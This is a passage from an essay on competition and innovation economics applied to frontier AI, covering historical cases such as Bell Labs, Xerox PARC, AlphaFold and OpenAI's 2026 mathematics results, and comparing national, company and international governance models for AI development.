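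Arrow accepted one argument on Schumpeter's side. His comparison assumes that the inventor can collect the full value of the invention, and a monopolist may find that easier because it has no competitors to copy it. In the example, a competitive inventor who loses more than 37.5% of the 800 to imitators keeps less than the monopolist's 500, so the monopolist has the stronger incentive. Imitation is common. Arrow pointed out that using an idea tends to reveal it, and that employees take what they know to their next job.

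He also defined monopoly narrowly, as a position in which nobody else can try to invent. He counted a firm that is dominant for now, but open to challenge, as closer to competition. His result is therefore a warning about secure monopolies in particular. In a working paper on how courts weigh innovation against monopolisation, Scherer (2005) likewise concluded that secure monopoly positions had tended to delay innovation.

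### A monopolist with something to lose

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that could lose its market to an outsider. Suppose both can bid for an invention, and the winner gets the sole right to use it. If the outsider wins, it charges just under 60, sells 40 units and earns 800, while the incumbent, whose cost is still 60, earns nothing. If the incumbent wins, it keeps the whole market and earns 900.

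The incumbent now compares 900 with 0, so it will pay up to 900 and outbid the entrant's 800. Its old profit of 400 no longer affects its bid because it loses that profit either way. The threat of entry has therefore reversed Arrow's ranking, even though costs and customers are the same. The extra 100 comes from avoiding price competition. Customers pay 70 if the incumbent wins and 60 if the entrant does, so the incumbent is more eager to innovate partly because it wants to keep prices up.

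This advantage can protect an incumbent that is bad at research. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, summarises their thesis as the claim that a monopolist who is inefficient at research may outspend more efficient rivals. In the example, the incumbent could spend 99 more than the entrant on the same project and still win.

The reversal depends on how likely the rival is to succeed. Let p be the chance that the rival gets the invention if the incumbent does not. Without the invention, the incumbent then expects to keep its 400 with probability 1 − p, so securing the invention is worth

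900 − 400 × (1 − p).

The invention is worth Arrow's 500 to the incumbent when p is 0 and Gilbert and Newbery's 900 when p is 1. This exceeds the entrant's 800 only when p is above 75%. An incumbent that thinks a rival is unlikely to succeed will therefore still be less eager than the rival. Real research, where nobody knows who will succeed or when, is often like this. For radical inventions, the incumbent's edge disappears. At a new cost of 10, either firm could charge its preferred price if it won, so both would bid 2,025.

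Some British evidence fits the idea that dominant firms innovate to keep their position. Griffith and Van Reenen describe work they did in the 1990s with Richard Blundell on British listed companies, using patents and a list of more than 4,000 important innovations compiled by experts. Within an industry, firms with larger market shares innovated more, and an innovation raised a firm's stock-market value by more if the firm already had a large share. But industries with more competition also produced more innovation. These findings can both hold if large firms try hardest to innovate when they face competitors.

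### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) comb ines these ideas in a model where each industry has two firms, either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose the leader earns 100 and the laggard nothing, while two level firms earn 50 each if they collude perfectly and nothing if they compete on price. The immediate rewards for innovating are then as follows.

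| | Perfect collusion | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Level firm moves ahead | 50 | 100 |
| Laggard draws level | 50 | 0 |

More competition encourages level firms to innovate, since getting ahead is how they escape the price war. It discourages laggards, whose reward for catching up is to join one. (They still have some reason to try, because they might later pull ahead.)

Competition also changes how many industries are in each condition. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate and stay level, so most industries consist of firms that more competition would push to innovate. When it is fierce, level firms quickly try to get ahead and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries have a laggard that more competition would discourage further. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an upside-down U. This result depends on the size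 of the lead and the ease of copying. With other values for these, innovation only rises or only falls.

To test it, Aghion and colleagues used 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin after financing costs, so an industry with a 10% margin scores 0.90. Patenting peaked at a competition score of about 0.95, close to the median industry's score.

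A successful invention can raise profits, which would make an innovative industry look uncompetitive. To address this, they looked at changes in competition that came from policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and the curve kept its shape. The same curve appeared when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

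Later studies have had mixed results. In *Competition and Innovation* (2013), Hashmi found a mildly negative relation in US manufacturing, which he could reconcile with the British result by assuming that British rivals were closer together in technology. Griffith and Van Reenen list supporting studies from France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, but also a Spanish study in which more competition simply meant more innovation. They judge that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" and that the relation is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge, though the second part of that verdict does not favour her inverted U.

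The statistician Andrew Gelman examined the paper in 2025, after two of its authors won the Nobel prize. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), he wrote that the dots on the original graph seemed to rise and level off, and that only the fitted line turned down. The line was a quadratic, which cannot level off and stay flat. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman then refitted the data with a bent line that could either flatten or fall. He found a probability of over 99% that it rises and then falls, which somewhat supports the original paper.

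But he got that result only by assuming, as they had, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also remained worried about using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition. The evidence for the rising part of the curve is stronger than the evidence for the falling part. It is enough to count against protecting comfortable incumbents, but it only weakly supports the idea that too much competition can reduce innovation.

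### How far this applies to frontier AI

Two features of these economic models fit frontier AI well. First, rivals are close behind the leader, and the lead has passed between OpenAI and Anthropic within months. A developer that holds back a better model can be fairly sure that a rival will release one, so p is near 1 and the replacement effect is weak. Second, the fixed costs are enormous, as Schumpeter's argument requires.

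The replacement effect probably still applies to some firms. Google earns a great deal from advertisements beside search results, and an AI system that answers questions directly puts some of that income at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic began with no such business to protect. A start-up's better product might therefore have mattered to Google mainly because it made the loss of this income look unavoidable.

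The need for money is a better argument for access to capital than for corporate size. Anthropic was a new firm in 2021, and outside investors, including Google and Amazon, paid for much of its growth. Arrow thought large corporations had an advantage in risky research because they could run many projects, each small compared with their revenue, and so insure themselves. That describes Google reasonably well, but not an independent developer that spends most of its gross profit on one line of research.

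Other assumptions fit AI badly. Gilbert and Newbery assume that only the winner gets the invention, as with a strong patent. But no patent keeps competitors from building a similar AI model, so the first developer gains a lead of several months. Suppose the profits in the example are for one year and the rival catches up after six months. An entrant that wins the race earns 400 in the first six months. After that, both firms have a cost of 40, and a price war leaves neither with any profit. Spending more can't keep the rival out permanently, but it may be the only way to stay ahead for another six months.

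In the model behind the inverted U, leaders do no research while they are ahead, because the laggard would automatically copy their previous step and remain only one step behind. But in AI, the leaders are among the biggest spenders on research. They may expect to get more than one step ahead, particularly if their AI systems speed up their research. Hashmi showed that when larger gaps are possible, the relationship between competition and innovation can be positive, negative or an inverted U.

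We can't tell where frontier AI would fall on the curve. Anthropic's 8% operating margin would give a score of 0.92 before financing costs, on the side where more competition still helps innovation. But research spending lowers that margin, and a developer that spent enough to make a loss would score above 1, even though 1 already represents perfect competition.

### What the rankings leave out

All these models rank firms by how much they would spend on an invention or how many inventions they produce, regardless of what the inventions are for. In the British data, a patent on a safer brake counts the same as a patent on a faster engine if later patents cite them equally often. In the numerical example, a firm would pay nothing for a change that made its product less dangerous to bystanders but did not affect costs or demand.

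Arrow's gain to society has the same gap, because it counts only buyers and sellers. When the price equals cost, the invention produces a gain of 1,000 and 20 more units are sold. If each of those extra units did more than 50 worth of harm to other people, the invention would leave society worse off, but the firms would still pay the same amounts for it.

Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might reverse the ranking. Of the three firms, they might prefer the secure monopolist, which would pay only 500, and worry most about the incumbent that would pay 900 because it fears a rival. But a firm that spends less on research does not necessarily spend more on safety, and a monopolist that is slow to cut its costs may be just as slow to fix a dangerous product.

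## Have large companies brought about revolutionary change?

An invention changes little until somebody turns it into something people can use. Arrow and the economists who followed him asked how much a firm would pay for an invention, but the firm that makes a discovery often isn't the one that spreads it. So for each historical case, it helps to ask who made the invention, who paid for it, who brought it into use and what competitors did.

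AI companies promise enormous change. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He thought this might include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancers, and he hoped for economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries. He also listed things that would slow progress: cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run, however clever the researcher, and data are sometimes missing. Amodei has an obvious interest in the forecast, and his essay discusses what the technology could do, leaving open whether large companies are good at bringing about such changes.

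### Bell Labs and the transistor

Two physicists at Bell Labs, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, built the first working transistor in December 1947. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which held a regulated monopoly over most American telephone service and wanted a smaller, more reliable replacement for the vacuum tubes in its network. Regulators let AT&T pass the cost of the research on to telephone customers. Few other companies could have employed physicists for years without needing a product from them.

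AT&T used transistors in its own network but left most other uses to other companies. From 1952 it licensed the transistor to firms that paid $25,000 in advance. Texas Instruments hired a Bell Labs chemist, Gordon Teal, and was selling silicon transistors by 1954. The Japanese company that became Sony put transistors into pocket radios. The US armed forces bought much of the early output at prices that radio makers would not have paid. William Shockley, who had led the Bell Labs group, moved to California to start a company, and eight of his employees left in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild and Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit.

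AT&T had a reason to be generous. In 1949 the US government sued it for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The decree required AT&T to license all its existing patents without royalties and largely confined the company to telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured how the decree affected later invention in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They paired Bell patents with other companies' patents of the same age, in the same technical field and with the same number of earlier citations, then counted how often later patents cited each group. In a 2017 version of the paper, they estimated that the decree increased citations of Bell patents by 17%. Young and small companies produced most of the additional inventions.

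The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, AT&T still bought the equipment it made, so competitors who could use the patents for free had almost no one to sell to. Free access to an invention apparently does little good where the former monopolist still controls the customers.

Citations are a rough measure of invention, and matched patents may differ in ways nobody recorded. The comparison also doesn't show whether a company that expected such a decree would have done less research. AT&T had already been licensing the transistor for four years by 1956, so the decree does not explain the transistor's early spread, although the lawsuit that led to the decree may. The case supports the claim that a large, secure company can produce a revolutionary invention, but it doesn't support leaving that company in control of it.

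### What Xerox did with the personal computer

Xerox used its profits from copiers to open a research centre in Palo Alto, known as PARC, in 1970. By 1973 its researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. They also developed overlapping windows and Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in the same building. Steve Jobs and a group of Apple engineers saw PARC's work in 1979, after Apple let Xerox buy some Apple shares. Xerox did not sell a commercial successor to the Alto, the Star, until 1981, and one workstation cost more than $16,000. Apple's Macintosh went on sale in 1984 for $2,495.

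PARC also developed the laser printer, which Xerox turned into a business worth billions of dollars, so the story people often tell, of a big company too stupid to use its own inventions, is incomplete. Xerox knew how to make laser printers and whom to sell them to because they are similar to copiers, but it had no such experience with cheap computers. The replacement effect explains little here, since the Alto did not immediately threaten copier sales.

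PARC's inventions spread beyond Xerox because visitors could see them and employees could leave. Robert Metcalfe, who had co-invented Ethernet, founded the networking company 3Com, and two other PARC researchers founded Adobe. With tighter secrecy and stricter employment contracts, Xerox might have kept its researchers' ideas inside the company for much longer.

### Google, OpenAI and the transformer

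The transformer followed a similar course at Google, but faster. Within two years of publishing the design, Google was using it to interpret search queries. In 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation, but did not offer it to the public. OpenAI had been building language models on the published design since 2018 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a competing product within ten weeks. All eight researchers who published the design eventually left Google, most of them to start or join younger companies.

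Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the compute, so this was not simply a small firm's victory over a large one. Researchers at a different large company had invented the technology.

It is also unclear whether Google's delay was a mistake. Its managers reasonably worried that a chatbot would make things up and damage the company's reputation, but they also had an advertising business to protect. Either motive would have produced the same delay, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. Competition can push a company to release a useful product it has been holding back, but it can also push the company to release one that isn't ready.

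### AlphaFold inside Alphabet

AlphaFold is stronger evidence in favour of large companies. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a blind competition, where the organisers compare predictions with laboratory measurements that the contestants haven't seen. Most of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

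Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its losses for years. In 2021 DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold and, with a European public research institute, opened a free database of the protein structures it had predicted. A year later the database held more than 200 million structures. A start-up that needed to raise money would have found it hard to give away the code and the predictions.

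Alphabet did not pay for everything, though. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971, largely with public grants. The archive held roughly 170,000 structures, some of which had taken years to work out. Academic competitors were also close behind. On the day DeepMind published its method, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published its own, somewhat less accurate program.

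Alphabet could have chosen not to make the 2021 database free, and DeepMind became less open when the technology became more useful commercially. In 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, but at first it offered only a restricted web service. Scientists protested, and about six months later DeepMind released the code for academic use. By then a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to design drugs.

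### OpenAI's mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from a model the company had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of the company's most expensive public service. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science.

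OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

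Formal verification here means translating a proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean version. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, though more than half of the main results still had no machine check.

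Even when Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, people have to decide whether that statement is the one the company announced. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution. Credit for the work is also disputed, because two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had seen their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

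On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Physicists use the theory successfully, but mathematicians had never shown that it is well defined. Five physicists reviewed the material. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that here too the formal theorem first offered was a bit too weak to establish the claim. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on.

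In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that this is not the existence proof required for the million-dollar Yang–Mills prize. The official problem description excludes proofs that show a series of approximations has a limit without establishing certain properties of that limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof is one of these. He and the committee could both be right, since the committee tested whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory, while Woit is asking whether the proof meets the terms of the prize.

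The proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the result a very important milestone, but he also believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the company supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour for an existing research programme. Amodei says AI will do roughly the same for biology. Such labour can be very valuable even without a new central idea.

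Competition has been close here too. OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Experts had not given a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). On 23 November the two companies published separate proofs of another conjecture, which computer scientists had been trying to settle since 1979. Anthropic's proof passed checks by three independent verification programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. If two companies can reach the same result independently, the world would probably have had it soon even without one of them, though the result may still have needed a company of that size.

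Nobody outside OpenAI can yet repeat the work. The model is unreleased, and OpenAI did not publish the prompts, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect whether a theorem is correct, but they matter a great deal for judging how good the model is.

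### Beyond the famous cases

All these cases are weak evidence because they are well known only for their remarkable results. Nobody writes popular histories of corporate laboratories that made only minor improvements for decades. Large companies also do most of the research, so they would account for many famous inventions even if they were bad at it. Suppose they spend 90% of the research money and make 80 of every 100 important inventions, and small firms account for the rest. Small firms would then produce 2.25 times as many important inventions per dollar, but most of the famous ones would still come from large companies.

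Studies that follow thousands of projects or people avoid some of this problem. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies for about 25 years to find out whether established firms buy start-ups to shut down competing products. Questcor, for example, had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infant spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and then did not develop it.

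An acquisition counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. After acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than non-overlapping ones. For example, if 50 of every 100 non-overlapping projects were still active, only about 38 of every 100 overlapping projects would be. Before the acquisitions, the two groups had developed at similar rates.

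The result also held for start-ups that had only one drug, which suggests that buyers weren't just dropping the weaker of several projects. Only 22% of the start-ups' inventors ended up working for the buyer, so talent wasn't the main reason for the deals. Deals between companies with overlapping drugs clustered just below the price at which companies have to notify the US antitrust authorities, which is hard to explain as an accident. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or 46 to 63 a year, were meant to kill a competitor.

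Most acquisitions were therefore not killer acquisitions, and those that were occurred mainly in drug markets with little competition. Even these might do some good, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to found start-ups. The overall effect on society is thus ambiguous. Buyers also have less reason to shut down projects in AI. A patent can keep a discontinued drug off the market for years, but the former staff of an AI project may soon compete with the buyer from another company.

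A large company can also hire the inventor. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, linked 760,000 American inventors to their job records. Inventors who joined an established company earned 12.6% more than those who joined a young one, but their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. This fits a model in which the established company pays an inventor with a threatening idea to work there, then leaves the idea unused.

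The same numbers would also fit less sinister explanations. Large firms may ask inventors to manage people or improve existing products, and some of that work never becomes a patent. Inventors may also choose an established firm when they want a quieter life. Whichever explanation is right, hiring good people does not ensure that a large company gets their best work. NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* places these numbers in the context of a puzzle about the whole American economy. The share of inventors in the workforce has risen by more than 70% since 2005, while productivity growth has slowed markedly.

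### Does centralisation suit breakthroughs?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that centralised systems are good at catching up and bad at finding something new. A central authority can concentrate money and staff on a known goal, but when nobody knows which approach will work, it helps to have many people trying different ones. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. An organisation that backs only one approach would need that approach to have a 65% chance of success to match them.

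Frey's evidence comes mainly from countries. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but fell behind in computing, where its planned microelectronics city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes. Japan then lost ground when the most important advances moved to software. In the United States, antitrust cases opened up the markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated. This account fits the finding that small firms made the most use of Bell's patents.

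However, countries differ in many other ways, and Japan also had a financial crash. And Frey's argument applies to a large company only if its managers back a single approach. Bell Labs and DeepMind each supported many lines of research, and one company could in principle fund all ten teams. But the same few executives would choose the teams, and they might cut off all the approaches that seemed strange to them.

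Later results have weakened one of Frey's AI examples. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract visual puzzles, while smaller methods had passed 20%. OpenAI's o3 had already scored over 75% on that test in December 2024, and in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Frey was right that making models bigger would not be enough, since o3 relied on new training that taught it to reason at length before answering, but that method came from one of the companies whose concentration worried him.

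### Who took the early risk?

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argued that governments funded the riskiest early stages of many technologies now credited to companies. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri. Public money, much of it military, supported early work on all four, and private investors mostly invested after the uncertainty had fallen. Douglas Engelbart's team also built the first mouse with government support, before PARC existed, and Canadian public funding helped keep neural network research going when few companies were interested.

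Mazzucato also objects to how the gains are shared. The US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra and lent $465 million to Tesla. Taxpayers bore the loss when Solyndra went bankrupt, but received only repayment and interest from Tesla.

Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for an ingredient is different from creating the product. The US military wanted its research computers to share resources and had no plan for online shops or mobile phones. Entrepreneurs found those uses by trial and error. Private money might also have paid for some of the same research a little later. Mazzucato's successes are a selected sample, as the companies' are. Japan's government spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on its Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce intelligent computers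 in the 1980s but produced very little of commercial value.

These replies weaken the idea that governments foresaw the results, but public money still paid for early research, and AlphaFold still needed the archive. Companies therefore deserve less credit for revolutionary change than their admirers give them. This doesn't mean that governments should run frontier AI projects themselves, since that would require very different abilities from funding early research.

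### What "well-run" has to mean

If "well-run" just describes companies that succeeded, the claim that well-run companies bring about revolutionary change is true by definition. The term should instead be defined by conditions that someone could check beforehand. The cases suggest four: funding that doesn't depend on quick returns, researchers free to pursue odd ideas, a way to get the results to users, and competitors or rules that make the results hard to shelve.

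| Case | Patient money | Research freedom | Route to users | Pressure against shelving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Telephone charges | High | AT&T's network, then licensees | Antitrust suit and decree |
| Alto | Copier profits | High | Weak for computers | Apple and departing staff |
| Transformer | Advertising profits | High | Strong, but not used for chatbots | OpenAI |
| AlphaFold | Alphabet | High | Free database | Academic competitors |
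| OpenAI's mathematics | Investors | Hard to judge from outside | Proofs published, model withheld | Anthropic |

The first two conditions, money and freedom, hardly vary, partly because laboratories without them seldom produce anything famous. Both seem close to necessary for this kind of invention, but they can't explain why AT&T's transistor spread quickly and Xerox's computer did not. The last two conditions explain more of that difference.

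Managers can provide long-term funding, freedom and a way to reach users, but they can't create their own competitors or the laws that force them to share patents. A company therefore can't become "well-run" in the sense needed here through its own efforts alone. AT&T was about as well managed as a research company could be, yet a good part of what its inventions achieved outside telephones depended on pressure from a government lawsuit against it.

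Frontier developers meet some of these conditions today. They have close competitors and hundreds of millions of users. But they can't wait as long for returns on research as AT&T could, since OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and have to pay for compute whether or not the research succeeds.

The 1956 remedy, which made Bell license its patents for free, would also be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. Bell's patents let small companies make better electronics, and the worst likely result was a poor product. Forcing a developer to share a frontier model would also spread its benefits, but everyone who received a copy would keep any dangerous abilities it had, as with an open-weight release.

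## Would a government or international project be safer than companies?

A public project could restrict control of dangerous models to a small group that doesn't answer mainly to shareholders. Writers on AI governance have proposed several versions, modelled on earlier projects to develop the atomic bomb, particle physics and communications satellites. Most would keep using the companies' staff and data centres but change who directs the work or who receives the profits.

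In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) wrote that he knew of no international organisation running a frontier AI project and no national government publicly doing so. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. He argues that no plan for AGI will meet every reasonable demand, so it is fair to compare a plan only with others that have a realistic chance of adoption. The time a project would take to set up therefore matters about as much as its design.

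### The case for a Manhattan Project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028, much as it had with the atomic bomb. He expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems that improve AI, and argued that the first country to achieve one could gain a decisive military advantage. In his view, a start-up can't protect its models from Chinese intelligence services, which would need only to copy a model's parameters to have the whole model. He also argued that a company in a close race can't stop for months to fix a safety problem without falling behind, whereas a single national project could guard the models properly and use part of its lead to make them safe. He thought it absurd to let a start-up's chief executive command such a technology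 when the United States already had courts, a constitution and a military chain of command.

The safety part of this argument depends on the size of the lead. A project a year ahead of China could pause for six months and still be first. With a lead of three months, it could hardly pause, and the merger would only have replaced a race between companies with a race between states. Epoch found that China's best open-weight model was roughly half a year behind in computer security, so a project may not have much time to pause.

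The original Manhattan Project was fast. The US Army took it over in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. It was worse at keeping secrets. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed design information to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American bomb in 1949.

Most members of Congress knew less about the Manhattan Project than Stalin did. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders had heard of it, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after Franklin Roosevelt's death. Oversight by voters and legislators is one of the main reasons to prefer a national AI project to a company, but they could do little to hold the project to account if it were equally secret.

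Public ownership did not make the Manhattan Project easy to stop, either. The United States had started it because it feared a German bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb program, he left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work went on.

A national project would also combine AI with the state's monopoly on force. A government needs people to serve as its soldiers, police and prison guards, and they can refuse orders. Bostrom worries that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much military work, which would make a coup easier. A company with the same model would lack an army, though a powerful enough model could make up for that. Bostrom prefers that the company and its government both hold real power, in something like a double veto, so that a dangerous step needs the consent of both.

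The double veto protects people from abuse of the technology by the company or the government alone, but not from risks that both want to take. They may well want to take the same risks, since the company wants to win customers and the government wants to beat China.

### Private builders under public orders

Companies did much of the work even on the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, and contractors still run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Aschenbrenner expected a national AI project to look similar, with the government directing a joint venture of AI developers and cloud companies.

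Bostrom makes a similar comparison with arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. The US government typically owns no shares in them, but it is their main customer, vets their staff, stations officials in their factories and limits what they may tell foreigners. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company fill government orders first. As a buyer, the government has much less power over AI developers. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), Anthropic had 11,900 customers each worth at least $100,000 a year by the end of September 2026, so it could probably survive without the Pentagon's business.

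The government's legal powers are stronger. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an export-control directive. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the company had clearance to restore access by the end of the month, after dealing with policymakers' safety concerns. The government cut off access without owning any shares in Anthropic. It also acted without a vote in Congress, so the episode is better evidence that the executive branch can control a company than that the public can.

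Directives and rules may still come too slowly if AI changes from month to month. Bostrom therefore suggests putting government representatives inside the company or having a permanent board oversee it. The United States tried something similar in 1962, when Congress created Comsat, a private company for satellite communications. Telephone companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the rest, while the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Officials inside a company will hear of a problem sooner than a regulator will, though they may come to see things the way its managers do.

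A government could also back one company against the others. In one version of Bostrom's plan, the government would subsidise its chosen developer, keep advanced chips from competitors and let the developer buy those competitors. That company could pause for safety work without a domestic rival overtaking it. But customers would have no alternative, and the government would have no other supplier if it wanted to punish the company. Bostrom doesn't say whether he prefers one company or several.

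### What CERN and Intelsat were like

CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva that built the Large Hadron Collider. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. Its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Those terms suit physics, but a frontier AI project that published everything would give its most dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them. A "CERN for AI" would have to keep the shared costs and equal votes but drop the openness. Bostrom doubts that such a project could keep secrets, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection.

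An international project would also have to move much faster than CERN and have much more money. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. Anthropic alone spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times, which is several times what CERN spends in a year.

Intelsat, an intergovernmental body that built a worldwide satellite network, was closer to a business. Member countries invested in it, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Eleven countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and the first satellite was in orbit the following April. They could move this fast because the United States dominated at first, with the American company Comsat managing the system and holding about 61% of the votes. The permanent treaty that gave other countries more influence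 took effect only in 1973. An AI project that copied this timetable would begin as an American project with foreign investors and become properly international nine years later, which may be too late.

Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building their own network, Intersputnik. An international AI project would need a separate agreement that its members, and preferably everyone else, would not build rivals. Bostrom suggests that states willing to sign such an agreement might be equally willing not to compete with an American company in which they could invest. He admits that they might not be, and his doubt seems justified. China could present a joint project to its citizens as a partnership between equals, which would be hard to do with a 10% stake in an American company.

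The arrangements compare roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Speed | Security | Room to pause for safety | Who can overrule it | Who shares the gains | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | High | Varies by company | Little while rivals are close | Host government | Shareholders, and customers through low prices | None |
| One favoured company | High at first | One firm to guard | Some, if foreign rivals are well behind | Host government | Mostly shareholders | Months to years |
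| National project | High with enough money | Tight, but spies' main target | Some, if foreign rivals are well behind | President; legislature if informed | One country's citizens | Probably years |
| Public-private partnership | Fairly high | Good if officials vet staff | Depends on the number of rivals | Government, partly from inside | Shareholders and taxpayers | Months to years |
| CERN model | Low | Weak | A lot, if members ban rival projects | Member states, one vote each | Member states | Many years |
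| Intelsat model | Medium | Weak to fair | A lot, if members ban rival projects | Member states, by investment | Investing states | Under a year to begin |

No arrangement does well on everything. The ones most able to pause development need an international ban on competitors. A government that could negotiate such a ban could also use it to slow its existing companies.

### Bostrom's case for building on companies

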